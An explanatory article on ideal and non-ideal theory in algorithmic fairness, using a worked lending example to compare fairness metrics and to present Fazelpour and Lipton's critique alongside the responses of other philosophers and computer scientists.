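# Non-ideal Theory in Algorithmic Fairness

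## What are ideal theory, non-ideal theory and fair machine learning?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictive models treat people fairly when banks, courts, employers and public agencies use them to decide who gets a loan, bail, a job or a benefit. In its technical branch, fair machine learning, researchers usually define a fair state of affairs, express it as an equality between statistics for different groups, and adjust a model to bring it closer to that equality.

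Ideal theory and non-ideal theory are terms from political philosophy. Ideal theory sets out what justice requires under favourable assumptions, such as that everyone complies, and uses the result as a goal and a standard of comparison. Non-ideal theory addresses what people should do about actual injustice, given its causes and the real constraints on action. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) applied this distinction to fair machine learning in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, arguing that most of the field is ideal theory on a small scale and has the same problems. The distinction dates from 1971, and most of the formulas they criticise date from the 2010s.

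### The division of the theory of justice

The distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asked which principles should govern the "basic structure" of a society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. To find them, he imagined a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them, and the main institutions generally satisfy those principles. Ideal theory works out what the principles would be. Non-ideal theory comes afterwards and concerns principles for "less happy conditions".

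Rawls's ideal theory makes two assumptions. The first, strict compliance, is that nearly all agents do what justice requires, so the theorist can set wrongdoing aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the examples of crime by individuals and aggressive war by whole societies. The second, favourable conditions, is that a society is developed enough, economically and socially, to live by just principles if its members choose to. Rawls's citizens still face moderate scarcity and care more about their own projects than about other people's.

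If either assumption fails, the problem is non-ideal. Some non-ideal problems involve no wrongdoing because they result from natural limits or historical accident. Rawls's example was the lesser liberty of children. Others arise because somebody is already acting unjustly or an institution is already unjust. Philosophers call this partial compliance, meaning that only some agents do what justice requires. Problems of partial compliance include punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution and compensation for past wrongs.

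Rawls granted that the problems of non-ideal theory are the "pressing and urgent matters", but he put ideal theory first because he believed that nobody could understand those problems systematically without it. In his view, the ideal gives reformers a goal and a standard for measuring injustice. Existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from the ideal without sufficient reason, and reformers should begin with the most grievous injustices, which are the largest departures.

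He qualified this claim more than its later reputation suggests. He called the idea of measuring departures from the ideal "extremely rough" and left the measuring largely to intuition. He allowed that principles chosen for favourable conditions might no longer hold in bad ones, and he warned that principles for the basic structure might not suit private associations or smaller groups. A bank's lending rule is much closer to the rules of a private association than to a constitution, so applying his method to a bank's model goes beyond what he claimed for it.

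Philosophers still disagree about whether ideal theory should come first. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, defines it minimally as theorising that aims to characterise perfect justice, and then asks separately whether such theorising provides a benchmark for comparing societies, a target for long-term reform, or a gauge of how people may respond to injustice. It could serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

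### Three contrasts under one name

Philosophers after Rawls have used "ideal" and "non-ideal" to mean several different things, and have often talked past each other as a result. *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini, 2012) distinguishes three contrasts.

The contrast between full and partial compliance concerns what people owe when others don't do their part. Valentini imagines Sandra, a wealthy woman in an unjust society, who gives exactly the share that would end poverty if everyone else gave theirs, but nobody else does. A full-compliance theory can specify Sandra's fair share, but whether she should now give more is a further question.

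Utopian and realistic theories differ over which facts about human beings a theory should take as fixed. Suppose perfect justice required the rich to give 60% of their income to the poor. A theorist who takes ordinary selfishness as given might ask for 1% instead. The rich might actually give that much, but the lower target would make it harder to see how far they fall short of what justice requires. Rawls is somewhere in the middle. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls's principles depended too much on facts, while political realists think he ignored too many.

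End-state and transitional theory differ over whether reformers need to know what a perfectly just society looks like before they can choose the next step. As the economist Amartya Sen pointed out against Rawls, anyone can judge that a society without racial discrimination is more just than an otherwise identical society with it, even without an account of a perfectly just society.

A theory can be ideal in one of these senses and non-ideal in another. A plan of gradual reform is transitional, for example, but it may assume that every official will carry it out faithfully. A theory that takes selfishness as given may still describe an end state. Valentini concludes that no single level of idealisation is right, because theorists are often answering different questions. A theorist who wants to know how badly a society is failing should leave unjust conduct out of the assumptions, since a theory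 that takes such conduct as given won't count it as a failure. But the assumptions should include it if the aim is to find rules that will work next year. So when a critic calls a piece of technical work "ideal", it helps to ask which contrast they mean.

### A lending model

A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers. Each record contains features X, such as income and existing debts, a protected attribute A, and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that discrimination law or a fairness measure singles out. A learning algorithm searches these records for a rule that predicts Y from X, and sometimes from A as well. The prediction is written Ŷ. Often the rule produces a score first, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above a threshold.

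A label is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict. It may differ from the outcome people care about. For example, arrest records often stand in for crimes. In the lending case that follows, we assume that the label matches the outcome people care about.

The lender's model now assesses 100 applicants from Group A and 100 from Group B. In Group A, 50 would repay a loan, and in Group B, 30 would. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' base rates.

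| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay, approved | 30 | 18 |
| Would repay, refused | 20 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 20 | 12 |
| Would default, refused | 30 | 58 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers who get a loan (30 of 50 in Group A, 18 of 30 in Group B). The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get one (20 of 50 in Group A, 12 of 70 in Group B). Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay (30 of 50 in Group A, 18 of 30 in Group B). No real lender could fill in the whole table, because nobody finds out whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

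### What the metrics measure

A fairness metric is a formula that measures how far a model's predictions depart from some parity between groups or individuals. The simplest is demographic parity, equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. With a and b for the two groups, it reads:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The expression on the left is the probability that a member of Group A is approved. The lender fails this test by 20 percentage points. It also fails a looser version based on the "80% rule" in American discrimination law, under which one group's approval rate should be at least four fifths of the other's. Here the ratio is 30 to 50, or 60%.

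Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, where base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. In the table, for example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 50 people in Group A and 30 in Group B, the same approval rates as the model's. They thought a perfect predictor could hardly count as discriminatory. That is less obvious to someone who thinks past injustice explains why fewer people in Group B can repay, and who therefore sees the gap in approvals as what needs correcting.

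Their alternative was equalised odds, which is equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Under this condition, approval may be correlated with group membership only to the extent that repayment is. A perfect predictor always satisfies it. The lender's model satisfies it for y = 1, because it approves 60% of the people who would repay in both groups. It fails for y = 0, because it approves would-be defaulters in Group A more than twice as often as those in Group B. The model is fair by the standard of equal opportunity, a weaker condition that Hardt and colleagues also proposed. Equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 half, so people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

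Predictive parity reverses the order of the condition. Among those predicted positive, an equal share in each group must in fact be positive:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

This is equality of precision, and the model satisfies it because its precision is 60% in both groups. An approval therefore gives the lender equally good evidence of repayment in either group. When reading the literature, it helps to check the formula as well as the name, since Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024) prints the formula for equal opportunity under the label "predictive parity".

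So the same 200 decisions are fair by equal opportunity and predictive parity, and unfair by demographic parity and equalised odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a similar disagreement over COMPAS did much to start the field. Many American states and localities use this program to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, which violates equalised odds. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, as predictive parity requires. A model that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy both conditions when base rates differ.

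All the metrics so far are what Hardt and colleagues called "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on how group, outcome and prediction occur together, as counted in the table. Any lender with those counts gets the same verdicts, whichever features its model uses and whatever made the repayment rates differ. Hardt and colleagues considered this practical because outsiders can often obtain a company's scores but not its formula or training data. They also proved that quite different causal structures, which people might not judge equally fair, can produce identical counts, in which case no oblivious test can distinguish them.

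### Metrics that need more than counts

The lender usually can't avoid these problems by deleting the protected attribute from its records, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness, because other features carry the same information. A postcode, a first name and a shopping history may together reveal a person's group almost as well as the deleted attribute.

In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different approach, which they called fairness through awareness and which is also known as individual fairness. It requires that people who are similar with respect to a task be treated similarly. To make this exact, someone must first supply a measure d(x, x′) of how far apart two applicants are for the purpose of lending. The model satisfies the condition if, for every pair of applicants, their chances of approval differ by no more than d(x, x′). Two applicants at a distance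 of 0.05 could have chances of 70% and 74%, but not 70% and 90%. We can't tell from the table whether the lender meets this condition, because the table doesn't list individuals. Choosing d is a harder problem, because it means deciding which applicants count as similar, and that is most of what is in dispute. Hardt and colleagues cited the difficulty of finding a suitable measure as a reason for working with the outcome Y instead.

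Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

The arrow marks an imagined intervention. Both sides describe the same kind of person, a member of Group A with features x, but on the right-hand side the analyst sets that person's group to b and works out what else would have changed. If employers pay members of Group B less for the same work, the imagined applicant also earns less, so a model that relies on income may give a different answer even though it never uses the group variable A.

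Such a calculation requires a causal model, which specifies which characteristics influence which others. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that causal metrics are therefore more demanding than statistical ones. An analyst may be able to estimate an approval gap from the data but know too little about how the data arose to estimate the causal effect. Two metrics can also express the same ideal and disagree about a case. For example, "group membership should make no difference" could mean that approval is statistically independent of A, or that A has no causal effect on approval.

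### Three places to intervene

When a metric shows a gap, the usual remedy is debiasing, which means changing the data, the training or the decision thresholds so that the model scores better on the metric. Researchers sort these techniques by the stage at which they act.

Pre-processing changes the training data. The lender might resample or reweight its records so that group and repayment are no longer correlated, then train a model as usual. In-processing changes the learning algorithm so that it looks for the most accurate model among those whose gap stays below a set limit. Post-processing changes how the lender uses the finished model's output, for instance by setting a different score threshold for each group.

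Hardt and colleagues developed a post-processing method that needs only the model's prediction and the person's group. For each group, the lender sets two probabilities of approval, one for people the model approved and one for people it refused. With two groups, that makes four numbers. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the values that satisfy equalised odds with the smallest loss. These values depend on how seriously the lender takes each kind of mistake.

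In the lending table, for example, the model's true positive rates were already equal, but its false positive rates were 40% in Group A and 17% in Group B. One way to equalise them is to leave Group A as it is and run a lottery in Group B, where the lender approves about 79% of the people the model approved and 32% of those it refused. On average, 18 would-be repayers in Group B still get loans, but so do 28 would-be defaulters instead of 12. Group B's true positive rate stays at 60% and its false positive rate rises to 40%, so the model now satisfies equalised odds. It no longer satisfies predictive parity, because precision in Group B has dropped to 18 in 46, or 39%.

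The adjustment goes in this direction because the model was better at telling repayers from defaulters in Group B than in Group A. The lender has only the model's yes or no to work from, so it cannot improve its predictions for Group A. It can match the two groups' rates only by making its decisions in Group B less accurate. Sixteen more people in Group B receive loans they will not repay. Of the 18 good borrowers the model had approved there, about four lose their loans in the lottery, and about four of the 12 good borrowers it had rejected gain one.

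## Why was fair machine learning described as ideal theory?

The lender held a lottery among applicants in Group B to equalise its error rates, but did not address the causes of the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton thought this kind of remedy was typical. They argued that researchers who design such adjustments reason about one model much as ideal theorists reason about a whole society.

### From an ideal to a constraint

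Researchers begin by choosing an ideal of fairness. Dwork and colleagues chose the ideal that similar people should receive similar treatment. Others hold that a fair procedure affects protected groups equally, that group membership should make no difference to the decision, or that it may make a difference only where the decision's legitimate aims justify it. Fazelpour and Lipton found that some authors draw their ideals from American court cases and some from people's intuitions about fair allocation. A few, including Dwork and colleagues, cite Rawls.

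The researchers then express the ideal as a metric. This takes further value judgements, since the same ideal can have a statistical and a causal version. Equalised odds, for example, is a statistical version of the ideal that group membership may matter only where legitimate aims justify it. A causal version lets membership influence the decision along some pathways and not others, so someone has to decide whether a path such as the one from group to income to approval is legitimate. The researchers use the value of their chosen metric as the amount of unfairness. They treat the lender's 20-point gap in approvals as a 20-point departure from the ideal, and a model with a 10-point gap as closer to it.

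What remains is an optimisation problem. With demographic parity as the metric, it reads:

maximise U(Ŷ) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| ≤ ε

U(Ŷ) is whatever the decision-maker wants from the predictions, such as profit or accuracy, and ε is the largest gap in approval rates it will tolerate. If ε is 0.05, the two rates can differ by at most five percentage points. To impose the constraint, engineers change only the data, the model or its output. The problem does not include the reasons fewer people in Group B would repay. Employers might pay them less, or the lender's own staff might have sold them worse loans for years. The solution is the same in both cases if the counts are the same, even though in the second case the lender is the wrongdoer.

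Fazelpour and Lipton took their objections to this method from critics of ideal theory, above all Sen and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Anderson wanted theorists to start from an actual complaint, find out what causes the problem, and ask who should correct it. She criticized the argument that a just society would take no notice of race, so affirmative action departs from justice and should be abolished. That argument leaves out the question of whether ignoring race now would undo the effects of past discrimination.

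They took three criticisms of ideal theory from this literature and argued that all three apply to fair machine learning. Comparing the world with an ideal can miss some injustices and distort others. It gives too little guidance about what to do, and sometimes points to harmful remedies. It also leaves open who is responsible for acting when other people have neglected their duties.

They supported their claim that most of the field works this way with well-known examples rather than a count of papers. Four years later, Sahlgren described "most work" in the same terms, also without a count.

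### Certificates of fairness

Fazelpour and Lipton also worried that companies would use the metrics to answer public suspicion of machine learning in sensitive areas. A firm could easily carry on as before and present a good parity score as "a certificate of fairness".

They gave two examples from company web pages in 2019. IBM advertised that AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit of metrics and debiasing methods, could "examine, report, and mitigate discrimination and bias". Pymetrics, which sold a hiring platform, described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone. The lender could pass that test by approving any 40 people from each group.

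Pymetrics is the stronger example because it declared its own product free of bias, while IBM promised only that its software could find and reduce discrimination. Neither page shows whether customers or regulators believed these claims. Fazelpour and Lipton partly blame researchers, who had called their metrics "definitions of fairness" and then described any algorithm that satisfied one as fair.

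### Critics before and after 2020

Green and Hu (2018) had already made a similar complaint in *The Myth in the Methodology*. They said the field assumed that a general definition of fairness exists and that any system satisfying it is fair. They called the result a "mythic equivalence" between technical and social fairness.

COMPAS was their main example. The dispute over whether it treated Black and white defendants equally drew attention away from its high error rates for both groups and from the purpose it served. Criminal sentences have several purposes, including deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment, but a prediction of reoffending bears mainly on incapacitation, or locking people up so that they cannot commit crimes. Judges who see a risk score may give incapacitation more weight. Sentencing policy can then shift without public debate, and checking for parity between groups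 would not reveal the change.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made a broader criticism in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as criminal justice or employment, so calling a model fair in isolation is an "abstraction error". They described five traps that result from this error.

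In the *framing trap*, designers leave out part of the system whose fairness is at stake. A developer might guarantee that a risk tool's thresholds keep the racial gap in treatment below a certain percentage. But judges do not follow the tool consistently, and if they override it more readily for defendants of one race, the guarantee may not hold. The *portability trap* is reusing a method in a setting it was not built for, which can happen even when it moves from one court district to another. The *formalism trap* is expecting mathematics to settle what fairness means. An employer sorting CVs and a court deciding on bail may have reason to care about different kinds of error, and no formula can determine which kind matters more. The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. A risk score, for example, may change what judges think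 sentencing is for. The *solutionism trap* is failing to ask whether to build a model at all.

This was partly self-criticism, because two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped turn the 80% rule into a formal measure in 2015. Narayanan (2025) has since made a similar criticism in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writing that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

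The traps mostly concern what designers leave out of the model, so including more might avoid some of them. Fazelpour and Lipton's objection would still apply, because a designer could represent the judges, the local courts and the defendants' circumstances in detail and still minimise a gap without asking what caused it or who ought to deal with it.

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, cited Fazelpour and Lipton and accused the field of "algorithmic idealism". They meant the false belief that society is a meritocracy whose only defects are biased individuals and imperfect statistics. Fazelpour and Lipton had made a different objection, which was to the use of a just world as a standard.

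*Algorithmic Reparation* gives the example of a recruitment tool that Amazon developed in 2014. The tool ignored applicants' gender, but Amazon had trained it on ten years of its own employment data, in which most people were men. It gave lower scores to applicants with degrees from women's colleges, and Amazon eventually retired it. Removing gender could have worked only if the rest of the data had reflected merit. Davis and colleagues proposed models that deliberately direct resources to people whom society has denied them. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) later argued that the field should be founded on redress instead of fairness.

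The charge of idealism fits Amazon's method well, but it does not fit some other methods. A researcher may impose demographic parity because she thinks past discrimination explains the gap in repayment, in which case she clearly does not believe that society is a meritocracy. Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism would still apply to her method, because she would be closing the gap without asking whether closing it at that point does any good.

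### A lender is not a society

Rawls designed his principles for the "basic structure of society" and doubted that they would suit smaller associations. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, pointed out that prediction problems in policing or bail are much narrower, since they involve particular wrongs to particular communities. It is unclear whether Rawls's principles can support a metric for such local problems.

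This is a problem for researchers who cite Rawls in support of their metrics. It does less to weaken the argument of Fazelpour and Lipton, who conceded that most of the field's work has the limited aim of managing disparities in particular settings. Their comparison depends on fair machine learning and ideal theory sharing a way of reasoning, and a lender can reason that way, using a parity as both the standard and the target, whether or not Rawls would have approved of it.

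The comparison is also loose because equalised odds can hardly describe a just society. It does not involve Rawls's assumption that nearly everyone behaves justly, and a perfect predictor would satisfy it even in a thoroughly unjust society. It describes something like a faultless decision about the world as it is. Demographic parity fits the analogy better, because equal approval rates are what one might expect if nothing had ever held either group back.

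The fault concerning responsibility remains, and the small scale arguably makes it worse. A theory of the basic structure covers all the major institutions, so it can in principle divide duties among them. A lender's fairness metric covers only that lender, so it offers no way to work out how much of a gap that began in schools and workplaces the lender is responsible for closing.

Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts the analogy for another reason. Sen had objected that describing a perfectly just society does not help anyone choose between imperfect ones, because these are different questions. Stewart replies that researchers intend fairness criteria for actual populations, so the criteria are not remote in this way. He defines the ideal behind a criterion as what would hold if a model satisfied it for every possible division of the population into groups,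 which makes the ideal an extension of the working criterion. This is a good answer to the complaint that ideals of fairness are irrelevant to practice, but a lender can easily apply a criterion to its own applicants and still not know what to do about the result.

### Metrics taken from law

Fazelpour and Lipton's account also has a historical weakness. Among the sources of fairness ideals they listed the 1971 US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had once confined its Black employees to its lowest-paid department, and it then required a high school diploma and test scores for the better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and the Court ruled against the company, which could not show that they had much to do with the work. The ruling responded to an actual injustice by an identifiable employer, and non-ideal theorists say one should begin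 with actual injustices.

When researchers turned the 80% rule into a formula, however, they left out most of the legal reasoning. Selbst and colleagues explain that the rule is only the first step in a claim of disparate impact, which concerns a practice that harms one group more than others, regardless of intent. An employer whose hiring rates fall short of the rule can still reply that its test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can then try to show that the employer refused to use an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

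The later steps of the legal inquiry deal with reasons, alternatives and the conduct of a particular employer, all of which Fazelpour and Lipton found missing from the metrics. A researcher who keeps the 80% threshold but drops these steps treats a rule for starting an inquiry as a description of a fair result. Many researchers came to use the legal metrics as descriptions of a just world, although those metrics did not begin that way.

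### Metrics as evidence

Some researchers do not treat metrics as targets. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt (who had helped to devise the metric equalised odds) and Arvind Narayanan present statistical criteria as ways to "highlight" differences between groups. They then ask separately why anyone should object to those differences.

Fleisher develops this view most fully in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. He argues that two common uses of fairness metrics are mistaken. Auditors who conclude that a model is unfair because it fails a metric treat the metric as a necessary condition of fairness. Engineers who impose a metric as a constraint and call the result fair treat it as a sufficient condition.

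He argues against the auditors with an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and goes at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. In Room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In Room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. On average, ten coins in each room land tails, and the program wrongly predicts heads for three of them in Room A and four in Room B. The false positive rates are therefore 30% and 40%, so the program violates equalised odds, but nobody has grounds for complaint.

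Fleisher cites a case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva against the engineers. A bank scores mortgage applicants by postcode alone to turn away Black applicants, who mostly live in poorer areas. Because Black and white applicants within each postcode default at similar rates, a given score carries the same risk for both groups, and the bank satisfies a popular fairness metric despite discriminating on purpose.

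Fleisher concludes that a metric provides defeasible evidence, meaning evidence that further facts can cancel or outweigh. An evaluator should first work out which moral principles apply and what is known about the social causes, and then ask what pattern a fair system would produce in that setting. For example, a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can afford a loan should mean the same thing for every group. If repayment rates differ between groups, such a score will normally produce unequal false positive rates, which are then not a sign of unfairness. In the case of COMPAS, a false positive can mean needless detention, so Fleisher gives the unequal false positive rates more weight than the fact that a score means the same thing for Black and white defendants.

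Fleisher is also wary of changing a model merely to improve its fairness score, which he calls "news management". For example, raising white defendants' risk scores in COMPAS could equalise the false positive rates without helping any Black defendants. He credits Fazelpour and Lipton with a related point, and they had called many metrics "useful diagnostics". The two positions are close, because anyone who follows Fleisher's procedure must know something about the causes of a disparity before interpreting it, and the standard method leaves those causes out.

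Fleisher disagrees with Fazelpour and Lipton about the value of constraints and thinks that imposing one is sometimes the right remedy. For example, biased training data may make a model's scores mean different things for different groups. If the main harm comes from the model's errors rather than from an older injustice that the model compounds, making the scores mean the same thing for every group may correct the fault. Fazelpour and Lipton's argument therefore works best against constraints that engineers impose without knowing what produced the gap between groups.

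## Which injustices do parity measures miss?

An auditor who treats a fairness metric as evidence, as Fleisher recommends, still learns only about differences between the groups the metric compares. People can suffer injustice without any such difference, and a difference can mean one thing in one case and the opposite in another. Fazelpour and Lipton connected this limitation to a criticism of ideal theory from the philosophers Charles Mills and Elizabeth Anderson.

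### Ideals that hide oppression

In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), Mills accepted that every theory has to abstract, or leave out detail, but he objected to idealisation, or describing people and institutions as better than they are. A theorist might assume that citizens meet as equals, that families and courts work as they should, and that nobody inherits the effects of slavery or conquest. The theorist then leaves out oppression, or perhaps defers it to a later stage that is seldom reached. Mills wanted abstractions such as patriarchy and white supremacy, which are also very general but describe how actual societies have worked.

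Mills called ideal theory an ideology because he thought this omission served the people who gained from existing arrangements. To establish that, one would have to show that idealised theories help keep unjust arrangements in place, and some may not. Applying his work to machine learning, for example to assess a lender, requires only his more modest point that people tend to overlook an injustice when their theory has no term for it.

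An ideal can also suggest the wrong remedy. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), Anderson discussed American conservatives who argue from a colour-blind ideal that race-conscious policies should end. She replied that a gap between the ideal and the world need not cause the world's problems, so closing it need not solve them. She compared the conservatives' reasoning to that of a doctor who prescribes sleeping pills and aspirin for fatigue, insomnia and headaches without checking for depression or a brain tumour. She made the same objection to multiculturalists on the left, who imagine separate communities with equal esteem and therefore recommend distributing goods in proportion to each group's size, which is close to what demographic parity requires.

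Colour-blindness can make an injustice hard to notice. Rawls assessed a society from the standpoint of the social positions that a just society would contain, which include classes but not races. Anderson considers middle-class Black home buyers who can afford a house in a mostly white neighbourhood but buy elsewhere because they expect hostility. Their choice cuts them off from the networks through which people hear about better jobs, and the hostility stigmatises everyone of their race. An assessment from the standpoint of their class misses both harms, because they could afford the house and chose not to buy it.

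Most fairness metrics are not colour-blind in this sense, because their formulas include the group, A. But A is only a column in the lender's records showing who belongs to which group. Fazelpour and Lipton object that the analyst also needs to know what has made membership matter.

### A judge who refuses everyone

In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from non-comparative justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates the difference with a pie. How large a slice John should get usually depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie. But if someone has promised him the whole pie, what he is owed does not depend on anyone else. A non-comparative injustice is a failure to give someone what they are owed, however one treats other people.

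Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. The judge treats all of them equally, but each can complain that the judge ignored their case, and some will stay in prison longer than they deserve. Denying parole this way violates the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which prohibits arbitrary detention.

A judge who refuses everyone parole does very well on fairness metrics. If Ŷ = 1 means parole, the approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are zero in every group, so demographic parity and equalised odds show no gaps. Precision is undefined because nobody gets parole, so predictive parity cannot reveal a gap either. The judge satisfies individual fairness because any two defendants have the same chance of parole, and counterfactual fairness because the same person would also have been refused in a different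 group. Comparing more groups would not reveal a gap.

Under the standard method, researchers maximise a utility U(Ŷ) subject to the parity constraint. The poor accuracy of a judge who refuses everyone matters only if U includes accuracy. If the judge cares only about preventing crimes by released prisoners, refusing everyone is the best available policy. Even if U includes accuracy, the method allows gains elsewhere to offset a wrongful refusal, while the defendant may have a right to a proper hearing that such gains do not cancel.

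The two kinds of justice can also conflict. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several candidates equally deserve an academic honour, but there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring only some of them is unjust to the rest by comparison, so a committee that cared only about parity would honour nobody, and every candidate would get less than they deserve.

Automated hiring provides less extreme cases. Narayanan describes a test of Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, in which a recording scored much higher after someone digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. If such scores do not differ by race or sex, the tool will pass a bias audit, even though applicants may lose jobs for reasons unrelated to the work. Narayanan knew of no vendor of such tools that had let independent auditors check whether its scores predict job performance.

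*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists unequal performance between groups as one of several recurring faults in tools that make decisions about people by predicting their future. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, for example, and the recorded outcome may not be what anyone cares about. The training data rarely match the setting where an organisation uses the tool, and some social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A tool with any of these other faults could wrong everyone equally, and a parity measure would then miss the injustice.

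### Groups missing from the list

Parity metrics can miss comparative injustices too. Researchers usually choose which groups to compare based on American civil rights law, which covers characteristics such as race, sex and religion. Fazelpour and Lipton consider an employer whose appraisals depend partly on height or weight, although neither affects job performance. Short employees are then treated unfairly compared with tall ones, but a metric for race or sex may not detect this. A model may also create a disadvantaged group that nobody had thought to protect, such as applicants without a bookshelf behind them in a video interview.

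This omission is easier to correct, because A can stand for any recorded characteristic. According to Narayanan, British police changed their Harm Assessment Risk Tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. But someone has to suspect an injustice before choosing the comparison that would reveal it.

Some injustices are visible only when applicants are compared with people who are not in the data. Narayanan points out that employers use automated video interviews and screening games mainly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build these tools. The burden of performing for a machine therefore falls mostly on people with lower incomes. No metric computed on one employer's applicants can show this, because the people who escape the burden applied for other jobs.

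### Equal gaps with different histories

The usual measures of disparity are symmetric, so swapping the groups a and b in |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| leaves the value unchanged. Economists want this property in a measure of income inequality, since it should not matter which person earns which income. But Fazelpour and Lipton argue that with discrimination, it matters why a gap exists and what maintains it.

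Their example is American higher education, where white students' rate of representation differs from those of East Asian and Black students. The gap between white and East Asian students appears to favour East Asian students, despite a history of discrimination against them. The gap between white and Black students results from a history of discrimination against Black students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, so a university that tried to enforce it would change its admissions policy to remove both. An admissions officer who knew the history would have reason to treat the two gaps differently.

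The same decision can also have different consequences for different groups. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), Zhang argues that pretrial detention can do more damage to Black communities in the United States because injustice has already reduced their access to things people need to live as equals. Equal error rates would then still leave these communities with more harm, so Zhang defends lowering Black defendants' risk scores.

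A researcher could easily make a metric asymmetric by counting only the gaps that disfavour a disadvantaged group. But to decide which group is disadvantaged in a given setting, they would need the history that the counts leave out.

Causal metrics seem better suited to this task because they concern how a gap came about. An analyst might trace a path from group membership through schooling, employment, and income to a refused loan, which the lender's table does not show. Fazelpour and Lipton think this is still not enough. The calculation explains how group membership influences the model's prediction, but it does not determine how much of the effect is the school's fault and how much the employer's, whether the lender has a duty to respond, or what would happen if it did.

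Fazelpour and Lipton cite research which found that unemployment, imprisonment and poverty affect how people classify a person's race. A causal model with arrows running only from race to income would omit this reverse influence. Even a correct causal model would not help defendants before the judge who refuses everyone, since changing their group would not change the decision.

### Structural injustice

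Some injustices have no obvious culprit. The political theorist Iris Marion Young called an injustice structural when social processes put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while widening other people's opportunities, even though most of the people involved are pursuing ordinary aims within accepted rules. She argued that redistributing benefits may do little about such injustices unless people also change the processes that cause them.

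*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) applies this idea to Mandy, a fictional low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's growth has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and other landlords are doing the same. She applies for a bank loan, which an algorithm allocates. Under public pressure, the company has made the algorithm satisfy an equal opportunity metric, and Mandy gets the largest loan available. The company advertises its commitment to social justice, but Mandy still cannot afford to live in the city and will probably end up deeper in debt.

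The metric still matters in this example, because an unfair loan model would have added to Mandy's problems. But the example shows that a fair loan can be almost irrelevant to the injustice that made her need one. The example also fits Young's definition imperfectly, since Kasirzadeh gives much of the responsibility to one very powerful company. Philosophers disagree about whether structural injustice is a separate category. David Estlund objects that calling something an injustice expresses a grievance, and that a grievance makes sense only against a culpable agent. If he is right, Mandy needs to identify someone who failed in a duty, perhaps the company or the city council, and the loan metric does not help her do that either.

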